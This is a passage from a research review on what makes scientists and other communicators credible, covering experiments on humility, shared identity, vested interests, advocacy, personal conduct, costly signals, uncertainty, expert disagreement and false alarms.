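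Mentioning family life seems to add even less to a scientist's credibility. In *Narratives of hope and concern?* (van Eck and van der Meer, 2025), 882 Americans read a blog post by an invented climate scientist. In one version he described the day a heat wave closed his children's school, and in the other he gave official statistics on heat waves. Readers of both versions rated his credibility 4.97 out of 7 on average.

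Wilson's tone affected his credibility only when he told the family story. His credibility was then 5.18 if he said he was optimistic about the future and 4.70 if he expressed no feeling. Van Eck and van der Meer suggest that audiences expect a scientist to speak either as a neutral expert or as a concerned citizen, and respond less well to a mixture. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. They also cite earlier research in which scientists' personal and political posts on social media had little effect on their credibility.

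### Modesty and arrogance

Intellectual humility is the awareness that one's knowledge and beliefs may be limited or wrong. Unlike a smile or a family story, it directly affects how well someone does research, because a scientist who can't admit a mistake is unlikely to correct it. *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists* (Koetke, Schumann and colleagues, 2025) examined this trait in five studies with 2,034 Americans.

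In their first study, a survey, people who considered scientists humble also tended to consider them trustworthy (a correlation of 0.62). A generally good opinion of scientists could explain both answers, so three experiments followed, in which people read an article about an invented scientist. One article was about Dr. Susan Moore, who was studying treatments for long COVID. In the humble version a colleague called her "not afraid to admit when she doesn't yet know something", and in the arrogant version "not afraid to assert what she knows". A neutral version left out such remarks.

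| Scientist's topic | Trust if humble (1 to 7) | Trust if neutral | Trust if arrogant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatments for long COVID | 6.43 | 6.17 | 5.62 |
| Talking across political divides | 6.46 | 5.98 | 5.33 |
| Plant-rich diets and the climate | 6.28 | Not tested | 5.30 |

In both experiments with a neutral version, arrogance lowered trust in the scientist more than humility raised it. The increase from humility was significant for the political topic but not for long COVID. Koetke and colleagues suggest that people already assume scientists are fairly humble and react badly when one is not. They found no sign that the effect depended on the scientist's gender or on whether the name suggested the scientist was white, Black or Latina.

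Showing humility in one's own words is harder than having a colleague vouch for it. For the last experiment, Koetke and colleagues asked specialists on humility how a scientist might convey it, and used the answers to write interviews with a scientist who studied the benefits of taking a break from social media. In one version, the scientist admitted making a wrong prediction and changing their mind. In others, the scientist described the limits of the study's methods or of its results. The 679 readers noticed the scientist's humility in the versions that admitted a mistake or discussed the limits of the results. But average trust was only slightly higher in the humble versions, at 6.15 to 6.28 out of 7, than in a neutral interview, at 6.05, and the differences were not statistically significant. Ratings so close to the top of the scale had little room to rise.

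### Similarity of party, sex and race

The theory of value similarity holds that people trust those who share their values. If so, visible signs of a shared identity should help a communicator win trust. Sonmez, Makarovs and Allum (2023) tested several such signs together in *Public perception of scientists*. In March 2020 they asked 1,005 American adults to choose between two invented candidates for scientific adviser to their local government, and to do this five times with different pairs. The candidates' sex, race, field and employer varied at random, and half of the participants also saw each candidate's political party. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each trait alone changes a candidate's chance of being chosen.

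Among participants who did not see the candidates' party, professional traits mattered most. Physicists, medical scientists and environmental scientists were 16 to 31 percentage points more likely to be chosen than economists. University scientists had a 9-point advantage over government scientists. The candidates' sex and race had very small effects overall, partly because some preferences cancelled out. Democrats were 8 points more likely to choose a woman than a man, while Republicans were 6 points less likely.

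Party made more difference. Republicans favoured only Republican scientists, while Democrats liked Democrats and independents about equally. Participants who could see a candidate's party also gave less weight to field and employer. But when Sonmez and colleagues asked how qualified each candidate was, participants gave less weight to party and more to field. People seem able to recognise an opponent's qualifications and still prefer someone from their own side. Advising local government is partly political, so party might matter less for a scientist who only explains research.

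Matching the scientist's sex to the viewer's did not clearly help in the Instagram experiment either. Jarreau and colleagues measured how much viewers felt that scientists threatened their values and way of life. Women felt significantly less threatened after seeing selfies of men than after seeing the control posts, but selfies of women had no significant effect on them. Neither kind of selfie had a significant effect on men.

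### Plain language and humour

Most of the evidence on plain language comes from asking people what they want. For *They never appear on TV*, Rödder, Guenther and Joubert (2025) added questions about scientists who often appear in the media to the German and South African parts of the 68-country survey. The 1,000 respondents in each country rated statements about what such scientists should be like, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

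| Scientists in the media should ... | Germany | South Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Be well spoken and use accessible language | 4.14 | 4.38 |
| Have a good scientific reputation | 4.01 | 4.56 |
| Be charismatic | 3.46 | 4.05 |
| Share details of their private lives | 1.87 | 2.11 |

People in both countries wanted visible scientists to be both reputable and clear, and had little interest in their private lives. Those who thought visible scientists were articulate also tended to trust scientists more, with correlations of 0.43 in Germany and 0.38 in South Africa. But the question combined speaking well with using accessible language, and the correlation does not show that clearer wording would raise trust. When Rödder and colleagues asked for the name of a living scientist who was visible in the respondent's country, more than half of the respondents in each country gave no name, so many of them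 were describing an ideal rather than someone they had watched.

Ruzi and colleagues describe two earlier experiments in which a more entertaining style had drawbacks. One, by Davis and colleagues, compared two videos on climate change. In the first video, a narrator who claimed to be a scientist told a humorous personal story. In the second, an unidentified narrator used a serious documentary tone. Viewers on the whole liked and believed the documentary version more. The humorous version did better with people who had not been to college, and its viewers were more likely to answer three of four factual questions correctly.

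In the other experiment, Reif and colleagues showed people clips of scientists in television interviews and of professional science presenters on YouTube. Viewers found the YouTubers more entertaining and, on physics, easier to understand, but less competent. They rated both groups about equally on integrity and benevolence. Neither experiment isolated the effect of humour or plain language, because the clips also differed in other ways. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that people who enjoy or understand a clip will also believe it.

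### Belief and action

When researchers measured both trust in the scientist and belief in the research, trust usually changed more. The table compares the two changes as effect sizes. For the experiments on humility, these were calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

| Comparison | Trust in the scientist (*d*) | Belief in the research (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Personally affected or not (Altenmüller and colleagues, LGBTQ topic) | 0.33 | 0.12 |
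| Humble or arrogant, political topic (Koetke and colleagues) | 1.21 | 0.33 |
| Humble or arrogant, climate topic (Koetke and colleagues) | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| Admits a wrong prediction or neutral (Koetke and colleagues) | 0.15 | –0.07 |
| States limits of results or neutral (Koetke and colleagues) | 0.31 | –0.49 |

In the top three rows, the effect on trust is at least about three times the effect on belief. In the bottom row, the two effects have opposite signs, although the overall difference in trust in that experiment was not significant. Readers who learned about the limits of the results or the methods believed the research less than those who read the neutral interview. Admitting a wrong prediction made no significant difference to belief.

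Someone who learns that a study has weaknesses has good reason to be less sure of its conclusion, and can reasonably think well of the scientist who mentioned them. This lower confidence is a problem mainly for a communicator who hopes that appearing humble will make a claim more persuasive.

There is less evidence on whether a scientist's humility changes what people do. After reading about the climate scientist, 36 percent of those who saw the humble version asked for information on switching to a plant-rich diet, compared with 21 percent of those who saw the arrogant version. This is one of the few measures of what people did rather than what they said, but it lacks a neutral comparison. In the experiment on political conversation, readers were more willing to follow the humble scientist's advice than the arrogant one's, but not significantly more than the neutral one's. None of the humble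 interviews led significantly more people to ask for information.

Professor Wilson's family story left readers about as worried about climate change (4.83 out of 7) as the statistics did (4.78). Willingness to take action did not differ significantly, at 4.13 after the story and 4.00 after the statistics. Viewers of the ant videos supported public funding for natural history collections almost equally whether they saw the scientist (5.17 out of 7), the outside presenter (5.16) or only text (5.02).

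A single post or video may be too little to change such views. *Turning science into video* (2025), a pilot study on science communication for vocational students, reached the same conclusion about trust. People who follow a scientist for months might come to feel they know the person, but these experiments can't measure that.

### Relatable or expert?

Most of these experiments made an expert more relatable and kept the expertise constant. Jarreau and colleagues put a smiling face beside the laboratory equipment, and Professor Wilson was a climate scientist whether or not he mentioned his children. The results therefore provide little evidence on whether a likeable person without expertise can win as much trust as a distant specialist.

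The conjoint experiment comes closest to testing relatability against expertise, because participants had to weigh a shared party against professional traits in the same choice. But every candidate was a scientist, and a scientist's field is only a rough measure of expertise, since an economist may know as much about economics as a physicist does about physics. The comparison of YouTubers with scientists is closer to the everyday choice between an entertaining presenter and a specialist. Participants rated the YouTubers somewhat less competent than the scientists, and no higher in honesty or goodwill.

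Expertise can affect trust about as much as disclosure does. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (2025) looked at cases in which someone disputes a scientist's claim. Participants trusted the scientist less when the critic was an expert on the subject than when the critic was an expert in something else (*d* = 0.39). Only people with greater scientific literacy responded to the difference, so a relevant qualification may not affect the trust of part of the audience.

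A direct test would have four speakers make the same claim: a warm specialist, a cold specialist, a warm non-specialist and a cold non-specialist. It would have to measure belief as well as trust, and include people who already dislike the claim, because a personal connection backfired with them. Until such a test has been done, the evidence supports helping experts to be friendlier and less arrogant, but not replacing them with more likeable people who know less.

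## How do money, motives and advocacy affect credibility?

Many people who speak about a new technology have a vested interest, meaning they stand to gain something if the audience believes them, such as sales, research money or influence. Most of the scientists in the experiments on relatability had nothing obvious to gain. Listeners who know about a speaker's vested interest can explain the claim in two ways. It may be true, or the speaker may be making it only because of what they stand to gain. Psychologists call the resulting loss of confidence in the claim "discounting".

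### Speaking against one's own interest

Speakers may be more persuasive when they argue against their own interest. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested this by having students read the views of either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal on how much power the courts should have. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, which would have benefited him, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion*, a textbook chapter, cites the experiment as evidence that people trust speakers who appear to have nothing to gain.

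Readers may have credited the criminal with inside knowledge as well as honesty, which could also explain the result. A criminal who calls the courts too lenient knows something about how criminals see them.

In 1978, Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken distinguished knowledge bias, where a speaker's background has given them a one-sided picture of the facts, from reporting bias, where the speaker knows better but has a reason not to say so. Students read a political candidate's speech in favour of protecting the environment from a polluting business. Some had learned about the candidate's background, and others about the audience he was addressing. The speech changed more opinions when that information had led students to expect a different position, for instance when the candidate was speaking to supporters of business. Students then thought him less biased and thought the facts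 were the most likely reason for his position. When he told a friendly audience what it wanted to hear, they also doubted his sincerity.

A company scientist could have either bias. Years of working on a product might convince an engineer that it is safe even if it isn't, and checking whether the engineer is sincere would not reveal the mistake.

### What a warning is worth

Probability theory gives a standard for how much a listener should discount. A warning is evidence of danger only so far as the speaker would be less likely to give it if there were no danger. In the form known as Bayes' rule:

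odds of danger after the warning = odds before × (chance of a warning if there is danger ÷ chance of a warning if there is none)

Suppose a resident initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance (odds of 1 to 9) that a factory has contaminated the town's water. An independent chemist, a seller of water filters and an engineer at the factory might each warn of contamination. The table uses invented figures for how likely each is to do so.

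| Speaker | Warns if there is danger | Warns if there is none | Resident's estimate after a warning | Resident's estimate after no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent chemist | 90% | 10% | 50% | 1% |
| Seller of water filters | 90% | 60% | 14% | 3% |
| Factory engineer | 30% | 1% | 77% | 7% |

The chemist is nine times as likely to warn when the danger is real as when it is not, so a warning raises the odds of danger from 1:9 to 1:1. The seller often warns even when there is no danger, so the resident's estimate barely changes. If the seller always warned, the warning would carry no information, even when it was true. The engineer risks losing a job by speaking and usually keeps quiet, so the engineer's warning is the most informative of the three. The resident learns very little from the engineer's silence, but a filter seller who says the water is fine is worth listening to.

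Discounting a source still leaves some weight to anyone whose message depends at least partly on the facts. The correct amount depends on how strong the source's interest is and which way it points. People can make this adjustment when the interest is plain. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979), in *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, asked people to value used cars using estimates from sources who were friends of the buyer, friends of the seller or neutral, and who knew more or less about cars. What a source said had more effect when the source had more expertise. But a car has a price in dollars, and it's obvious which way a seller's friend will lean. A lay person would find it much harder to judge how far a research grant or a consulting fee has shifted a statement about safety.

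### Scientists who work for companies

People doubt an industry scientist's honesty much more readily than the scientist's ability. In *The (im-)moral scientist*, Rutjens, Niehoff and Heine (2022) asked 140 students in Amsterdam to rate a typical scientist. Half then rated a scientist at a university, and half rated one in the pharmaceutical industry. The morality score is the average of the ratings for honesty, sincerity and trustworthiness.

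| Average rating (1 to 7) | University scientist | Typical scientist | Pharmaceutical scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 5.74 | 5.10 | 4.12 |
| Sociability | 5.38 | 4.54 | 4.42 |
| Competence | 6.20 | 5.83 | 5.93 |

Students rated the industry scientist as less moral than the university scientist, with an effect size of about 1.7, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations. That is far larger than almost any effect of a friendly manner. The gap in rated competence was about 0.4. Students also thought the industry scientist cared less about preventing harm (3.88 against 5.11 for the university scientist) and was less driven by curiosity. The study cannot show that money caused the suspicion. Students may have distrusted drug companies in particular, and might have rated a scientist at a telescope maker more highly. The participants were also young, and more than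 three-quarters were women.

People can distrust someone with a vested interest without changing what they believe about the matter in dispute. Natasha van Antwerpen and colleagues examined this in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, the experiments in which an expert critic damaged a scientist's credibility more than a critic from another field did. Each participant read 16 very short news articles on uncontroversial findings, such as birds flying higher on moonlit nights. In every article another scientist called the findings "debatable". In half the articles this critic had a conflict of interest, either a financial interest (one worked for a maker of weight-loss pills) or a commitment to a rival theory.

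By the logic of the water example, readers should give less weight to a critic with a conflict of interest and so keep more faith in the original claim. This effect was small among 105 psychology students. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated their belief in the claim at 6.06 when the critic had a conflict of interest and 5.67 when the critic had none (*d* = 0.21). The effect on their trust in the scientist who made the claim was even smaller (*d* = 0.15). The critic's conflict of interest had no significant overall effect on either rating in two further samples recruited online, one of 110 people from 22 countries and the other of 105 Australians.

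The Australians did, however, trust the critic less when he or she had something to gain (3.96 against 4.95, *d* = 0.40), but this did not affect how they judged the claim the critic was attacking. This may be partly because the conflict of interest was easy to miss. Participants correctly identified whether a critic had relevant expertise in nearly 14 of the 16 articles, but whether the critic had a conflict of interest in only 12.

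The null result may also reflect a sample too small to detect an effect on belief. For the Australians, a critic's expertise changed trust in the critic by *d* = 0.93 and belief in the claim by 0.24, about a quarter as much. If the effect of a conflict of interest on trust carried over to belief at the same rate, belief would change by about 0.10, which a sample of 105 might well miss. The experiments also had no version without a critic, so they can't show how much harm a critic with a vested interest still does, which matters to scientists under attack from an industry.

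### Advocacy by scientists

A scientist who recommends a policy may seem to have an agenda even with no money at stake. Messling, Lu and van Eck interviewed 47 climate scientists for *Advocacy defending science or destroying it* and found widespread concern that advocacy compromises impartiality and invites accusations of biased research. Other interviewees considered it their duty to warn the public.

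John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested this worry in an experiment run in 2014 and published in 2017. One of the team describes it in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. More than 1,200 American adults read the biography of an invented climate scientist and one Facebook post in which he promoted a recent interview. The post came in six versions, ranging from a description of new evidence, such as the level of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, to a call for a specific policy, either limiting emissions from coal-fired power stations or building more nuclear plants. In versions between these, he discussed the risks and benefits of several policies, or called for action on climate change without saying what kind.

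Only the call for nuclear plants lowered the scientist's credibility, and Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* reports that it suffered "only slightly". The call for limits on coal did not lower it, and none of the posts noticeably harmed the reputation of scientists in general. Kotcher and his colleagues think the specific policy mattered more than the act of recommending one.

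A later experiment on a related question gives some support to this reading. Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019), in *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, had an invented climate researcher recommend one of six policies. On a scale from –1 to +1, his credibility fell by 0.07 when he recommended more nuclear power and by 0.06 when he recommended a stable human population, the two policies that participants liked least. People seem to find a scientist less credible when he recommends something they don't want, as the theory of value similarity would predict. Neither experiment rules out other explanations, such as a suspicion that anyone who advocates nuclear power has ties to the industry.

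Kotcher's result covers mild advocacy. Participants saw a post about an interview, not the interview itself, and rated every version as more scientific than political. The scientist never mentioned a party, joined a march or broke the law. He was also an older white man, who may be freer to take sides than other scientists. Conservatives found him less credible than other participants did, whether or not he recommended anything. In a commentary quoted in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), the climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the findings but warned that they should "not be mistaken as a green light" for scientists to speak without regard for the consequences.

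The experiment also measured only credibility. The psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky told Eos that whether a credible scientist's statement changes anyone's attitude is "a different question".

### Warnings and perceived politics

People can see scientists as liberal or conservative even when the scientists recommend nothing. In *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues*, Vraga, Myers and colleagues (2018) gave 808 Americans part of a newspaper opinion piece by an invented scientist. He described the risks of influenza, severe weather, climate change or marijuana, but offered no solutions. Participants then guessed his politics on a five-point scale from very conservative to very liberal.

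Compared with the flu article, the marijuana article moved people's guesses about his politics almost half a point in the conservative direction, and the climate change article moved them a quarter of a point in the liberal direction. On average, people still placed him near the middle of the scale. Liberals reacted most strongly to the marijuana warning, rating him about one point more conservative, while conservatives' guesses moved by 0.43.

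Vraga and colleagues also conclude that his credibility generally fell when he spoke about a controversial risk, but their figures support this better for marijuana than for climate change. The biography introduced him as an expert in public health for the articles on flu and marijuana, and in meteorology for those on weather and climate, so the fairest comparisons are within each pair. His credibility was 0.56 of a point lower, or about 0.4 standard deviations, when he warned about marijuana than when he warned about flu. It was 0.08 lower when he warned about climate than when he warned about weather, which was not a significant difference.

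Perceived politics does not explain this overall fall, and seems to have worked in opposite directions for different readers. Vraga and colleagues estimated how much of the change in credibility came from participants' guesses about the scientist's politics. Through these guesses, the marijuana warning raised his credibility by 0.22 among conservatives and lowered it by 0.40 among liberals. For climate change, the effect was –0.23 among conservatives, with no effect among liberals. These estimates are weaker evidence than the differences between articles, because the researchers assigned the articles at random but not the guesses. Participants who found the scientist unconvincing may then have guessed that he belonged to the other side. A programming error also gave the credibility questions eight buttons but labels from 1 to 7, although everyone saw the same faulty scale.

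The two George Mason experiments don't necessarily conflict, even though a call for limits on coal did no harm in one and a plain description of a risk did harm in the other. Kotcher's team compared statements about climate change only with each other. If the subject itself put some people off, it would have done so in all six versions, and the comparison could not have detected it.

The marijuana result is harder to reconcile with the idea that people trust speakers who say the unexpected. Readers of the flu and weather articles tended to guess that the scientist was slightly liberal. A warning about marijuana was therefore a little out of character, like the candidate's speech to supporters of business, and should have made him more believable. Perhaps too few readers had any expectation of him to be surprised. The advantage of saying the unexpected seems to depend on the audience knowing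 clearly what to expect, as it does with a convicted criminal, who stands to gain from weaker courts.

### Practising what one preaches

Audiences may also judge a speaker's sincerity by conduct. A scientist who asks others to fly less and boards a plane gives them a reason to think the problem isn't so serious. In 2016 Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber published two online surveys in which Americans read about a climate researcher's talk and then learned how much energy the researcher used in private life. The 2019 experiment repeated part of this work with 3,646 people and added the six policies.

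In both studies, participants imagined a talk by a distinguished researcher who advised the audience to fly less, save energy at home and use public transport. An audience member then asked about his own energy use. In one version, he had a modest home, efficient appliances and a slightly more expensive green electricity supplier. In the other, he had a large home and a high energy bill, and had done nothing to reduce it.

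| Outcome in the 2019 experiment | Low energy use | High energy use |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's credibility (–1 to +1) | +0.51 | +0.07 |
| Support for five of the six policies (1 to 5) | About 0.2 higher | About 0.2 lower |
| Support for renewable energy (1 to 5) | No significant difference | No significant difference |

In 2016 the equivalent credibility scores were +0.55 and 0.00, so the effect is large and repeatable. It held whether or not people thought climate change was important, and the researcher's sex made no difference. The researcher's home energy use affected their credibility about six times as much as their support for nuclear power did.

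Some of the effect comes from the way Attari and colleagues measured credibility. Among their six questions, they asked whether the researcher's behaviour was consistent with his advice and whether he had good reasons for it. Participants who understood that he used a lot of energy were bound to rate him lower on consistency, whatever they thought of his science. The experiment also had no version that left out his energy use, so it does not show whether low use raised his credibility or high use reduced it.

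The effect on policy support was much smaller, at roughly 0.2 standard deviations between the randomly assigned versions. Only this difference can be put down to the researcher's conduct. The paper also reports that, after he recommended a carbon tax, 26 of the 34 participants who found him least credible opposed the tax, while 69 of the 81 who found him most credible supported it. But people who dislike carbon taxes are likely to think poorly of anyone who recommends one, and the participants gave their view of the policy before they rated him.

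Indiana University's announcement, *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible when they practice what they preach* (2016), quotes Attari as saying that advocates of saving energy "need to be the change they wish to see". It also says that Americans are more likely to follow the advice of climate scientists who do this. That goes beyond the evidence, because the surveys recorded only what people said they intended to do. In the 2019 data, the statistical model estimated that 32 percent of people who gave the lowest credibility score intended to save energy at home, compared with 92 percent of those who gave the highest. Like the figures on the carbon tax, these partly reflect what people already thought about climate change.

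Researchers who lose credibility through hypocrisy can regain it by changing their behavior. In another survey, 1,772 people rated a researcher who had once flown all over the world or wasted energy at home but had since changed. They found him about as credible as a researcher with a low carbon footprint. Partial reform was enough, such as cutting back from regular flights to two a year, or replacing light bulbs and turning down the thermostat.

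Some evidence also comes from real behaviour rather than surveys, which is rare in this research. Attari and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Gordon Kraft-Todd and others, who found that people promoting solar panels were far more successful if they had installed panels on their own homes. However, the promoters chose whether to install panels, and those who did may have been more enthusiastic or better informed to begin with.

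### Paying a price

Someone who promotes solar power without believing in it would be reluctant to pay for solar panels, so audiences can take installing them as evidence of sincerity. This is an example of a costly signal, an act that an insincere person would be reluctant to take. Giving up a salary or breaking with old allies may also be evidence of sincerity, as may resigning from an AI company to warn the public.

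The water example shows both the value of such a signal and its limit. Suppose the chemist's 10 percent chance of giving a false warning consists of a 4 percent chance of making one up for publicity and a 6 percent chance of an honest mistake. If the chemist gives up a career to speak, the resident can rule out publicity as a motive. The chance of a false warning falls to 6 percent, and the resident's estimate of danger rises from 50 percent to about 63. Further sacrifice can't raise the estimate, because people have also made great sacrifices for false beliefs, and the chance of an honest mistake remains. In the terms Eagly and her colleagues used, sacrifice is evidence against reporting bias but not against knowledge bias.

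People can also lose allies by changing their minds. Mark Lynas, a British environmental writer, helped destroy GM crops in the 1990s and later became a prominent supporter of them, which put him at odds with many former allies. In 2019 Benjamin Lyons and colleagues published an experiment that used video of Lynas. Some participants saw him only make the case for GM crops. Others saw him say that he had once opposed them and had changed his mind, and a third group also heard him explain why.

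Both accounts of Lynas's conversion improved attitudes to GM crops more than the plain argument did, but the fuller account worked no better than the short one. If the accounts had worked because converting was a sacrifice, people should have found Lynas more credible when they knew his history, and this should have accounted for their change of attitude. In "Strong arguments, not costly signals", Lyons and colleagues found instead that the conversion made his arguments seem stronger.

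The experiment is good evidence that a convert can be more persuasive than an ordinary supporter, but weaker evidence about why. The researchers controlled which video people saw but not how strong they found the arguments, and people who have just become more favourable to GM crops will probably find the arguments for them stronger. A convert's story is also an argument, since the audience learns that someone who knew the objections well no longer finds them convincing. Viewers may not have known how much Lynas had given up by changing his mind. He lost allies, but he also gained a new audience and a subject for his books, so a sceptic could find a motive for his conversion.

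An experiment could test whether converts are more persuasive when they lose something by speaking out. It would keep the arguments and the change of mind the same, and vary only what happens to the speaker as a result. One speaker might lose a job, another might lose nothing, and a third might be hired by the other side. If the first persuaded no more people than the second, the loss would have added nothing to the persuasive effect of having changed one's mind.

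## What do uncertainty, disagreement and failed predictions do to credibility?

Even a speaker with nothing to gain can be mistaken, and the evidence on a new technology is usually incomplete. A scientist might give a range around a number, admit that the evidence is limited, or report that other experts disagree. Some scientists have also been wrong before, and listeners may trust their next warning less as a result. Audiences react to these situations differently, but general advice to "communicate uncertainty" doesn't distinguish between them.

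*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes direct uncertainty, about a fact or number itself, from indirect uncertainty, about the quality of the evidence behind it. For example, saying that there are "between 40 and 60 tigers" expresses direct uncertainty, while adding that "nobody has counted them properly" expresses indirect uncertainty.

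### Ranges and vague doubts

Many scientists fear that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this fear in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and the rest read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table shows the average effects of adding the range or the sentence to the figure across all four online experiments.

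| Outcome (*d*) | Numerical range | Sentence without numbers |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | –0.15 | –0.55 |
| Trust in the source | –0.03 (not significant) | –0.21 |

Readers had some reason to prefer the range. It put the error in the unemployment figure at about 5 percent either way, while readers of the sentence might have imagined a much larger one. But halving or doubling the range did not change how uncertain the figure seemed. In the third experiment, the reported fall in unemployment was 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. People who saw this range trusted the figure about as much as people who saw the figure alone. Numbers may reassure people partly because they look precise. The word "estimated" did not affect trust either, but only because readers did not take it as a sign of uncertainty.

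The BBC experiment involved 1,531 readers of a real article from October 2019. Some saw the unemployment rate given as "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". They noticed the uncertainty, but trusted the figure, the statisticians and the journalist as much as other readers did. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same with COVID-19 statistics in a survey experiment on 10,519 people. Giving a range slightly lowered trust in the number but not in the source. Saying only that the number was uncertain could lower both.

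Most of these numbers describe the present or recent past and come from agencies that count or measure things. A range for the chance of an unprecedented disaster is based on judgement, so it may not reassure people in the same way.

### Experts who disagree

People tend to respond worse to reports that experts disagree than to other kinds of uncertainty. Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, collected 48 publications with 68 experiments on 38,947 people. They counted a result as negative if people believed the message less, found it less credible or were less willing to follow its advice. Disagreement among experts had negative effects in 17 publications and positive overall effects in none. Admitting gaps in knowledge had positive effects about as often as negative ones. Ranges and probabilities had only positive or neutral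 effects by their count, although their list includes a 1995 study by Johnson and Slovic in which ranges raised trust but lowered perceived expertise.

Only about four of the 17 negative results recorded a loss of credibility. In most of the 17, people became less sure of the claim or thought that scientists were less sure of it, which is a sensible response to news of a dispute. Gustafson and Rice point out that disagreement, unlike a range, is direct evidence against a claim, because it shows that someone with relevant knowledge rejects it. They also cite research in which people preferred ambiguity to conflict. Experts may therefore do less harm by all saying "we don't know" than by confidently contradicting one another.

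Telling people that experts agree does not help with every audience. In one study in the review, Aklin and Urpelainen told people that 60, 80 or 98 percent of experts agreed on an environmental policy. Stronger agreement raised support among people who already trusted scientists but lowered it among those who did not, perhaps because near-unanimity looked to them like collusion.

*A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 71 studies with 62,895 participants. This newer analysis found smaller effects and a somewhat different pattern.

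| What the message conveyed | Effect on credibility (*d*) | Effect on attitudes to the claim or topic (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps or limits in knowledge | +0.09 | –0.05 (not significant) |
| Imprecision, usually as a range or probability | –0.06 (not significant) | –0.15 |
| Disagreement among experts | –0.08 (not significant) | –0.12 |

All of these are below the conventional threshold for a small effect, and the attitude figure for imprecision comes from only three studies. None of the three kinds of uncertainty significantly changed what people intended to do. On this evidence, disagreement slightly reduces support for the claim but does not clearly damage the speaker's credibility.

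In the latest summary, *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result. They found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source across 28 studies, 23 of which had null results. They criticise the experiments because most used invented communicators, and because the comparison message sometimes claimed certainty and sometimes did not mention uncertainty. Researchers also disagree about how to measure uncertainty. *The measurement of uncertainty in science communication* (2026) counted 68 different measures in 58 studies.

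An average near zero can also hide effects in opposite directions. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025), stating uncertainty lowered people's trust in evidence that fitted their beliefs and raised their trust in evidence that contradicted them. Van der Bles and her colleagues found no such split over migration in their 2020 experiments, but they compared people for and against immigration, not people who did and did not expect the number they read. If the newer result holds for warnings, caveats will make a speaker less credible to people who are already worried and more credible to doubters.

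Caveats may also reduce the number of people who see a message. For *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024) analysed more than two million social media posts and ran an experiment. They concluded that findings worded with uncertainty spread less. People who follow science online may therefore see mostly findings stated confidently.

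### When the evidence changes

Most of these experiments end a few minutes after the message, before anyone can find out whether the scientist was right. But a confident statement harms its speaker most if it later turns out to be wrong. For *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues showed 800 people an invented health authority's statement that a new COVID-19 vaccine had no link to inflammation of the heart muscle, then told them that new evidence had overturned it. The authority lost less trust if its statement had mentioned uncertainty. The review *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a similar experiment by Batteux and colleagues, in which a vaccine proved less effective than a government representative had said. Trust generally fell, but it fell less among people who had first heard a version that expressed uncertainty.

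Governments have made the same mistake with more at stake. In September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. After the invasion, inspectors found no active weapons, and an official inquiry concluded that the dossier had left out or played down warnings about the limits of the intelligence.

A speaker who always hedges will rarely be proved wrong, but will also tell people very little. A researcher interviewed in Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024) argued that scientists have a duty to be open with the public, whatever the effect on trust.

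### False alarms

A warning can turn out to be a false alarm even when the forecaster has made no mistake. Emergency planners worry about the cry-wolf effect, in which people ignore a warning after several false alarms. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested for this effect with a game about icy roads. The 354 participants included in the analysis each decided whether to spread salt on 60 winter nights. Salting cost $1,000 of play money and failing to salt before a frost cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of frost was above one in five.

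A computer aid advised participants to salt when the chance of frost reached a threshold, which was 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent depending on the group. Half of the groups also saw the probability itself. There were 18 frosts.

| Aid warned from | Warnings | False alarms | Missed frosts | Trust, advice only (1 to 6) | Trust, advice and probability (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 2.29 | 2.38 |
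| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 2.42 | 2.83 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 2.69 | 2.77 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 2.57 | 2.94 |

More false alarms meant less trust, but the differences were modest. Raising the warning threshold from a 20 to a 30 percent chance of frost did not significantly improve trust, decisions or willingness to follow the advice. Stating the probability of frost at the 20 percent threshold improved decisions and made people more likely to follow the advice, and its effect on trust fell just short of significance. People trusted the aid that warned least often, which missed 11 of the 18 frosts, but they did not follow its advice much.

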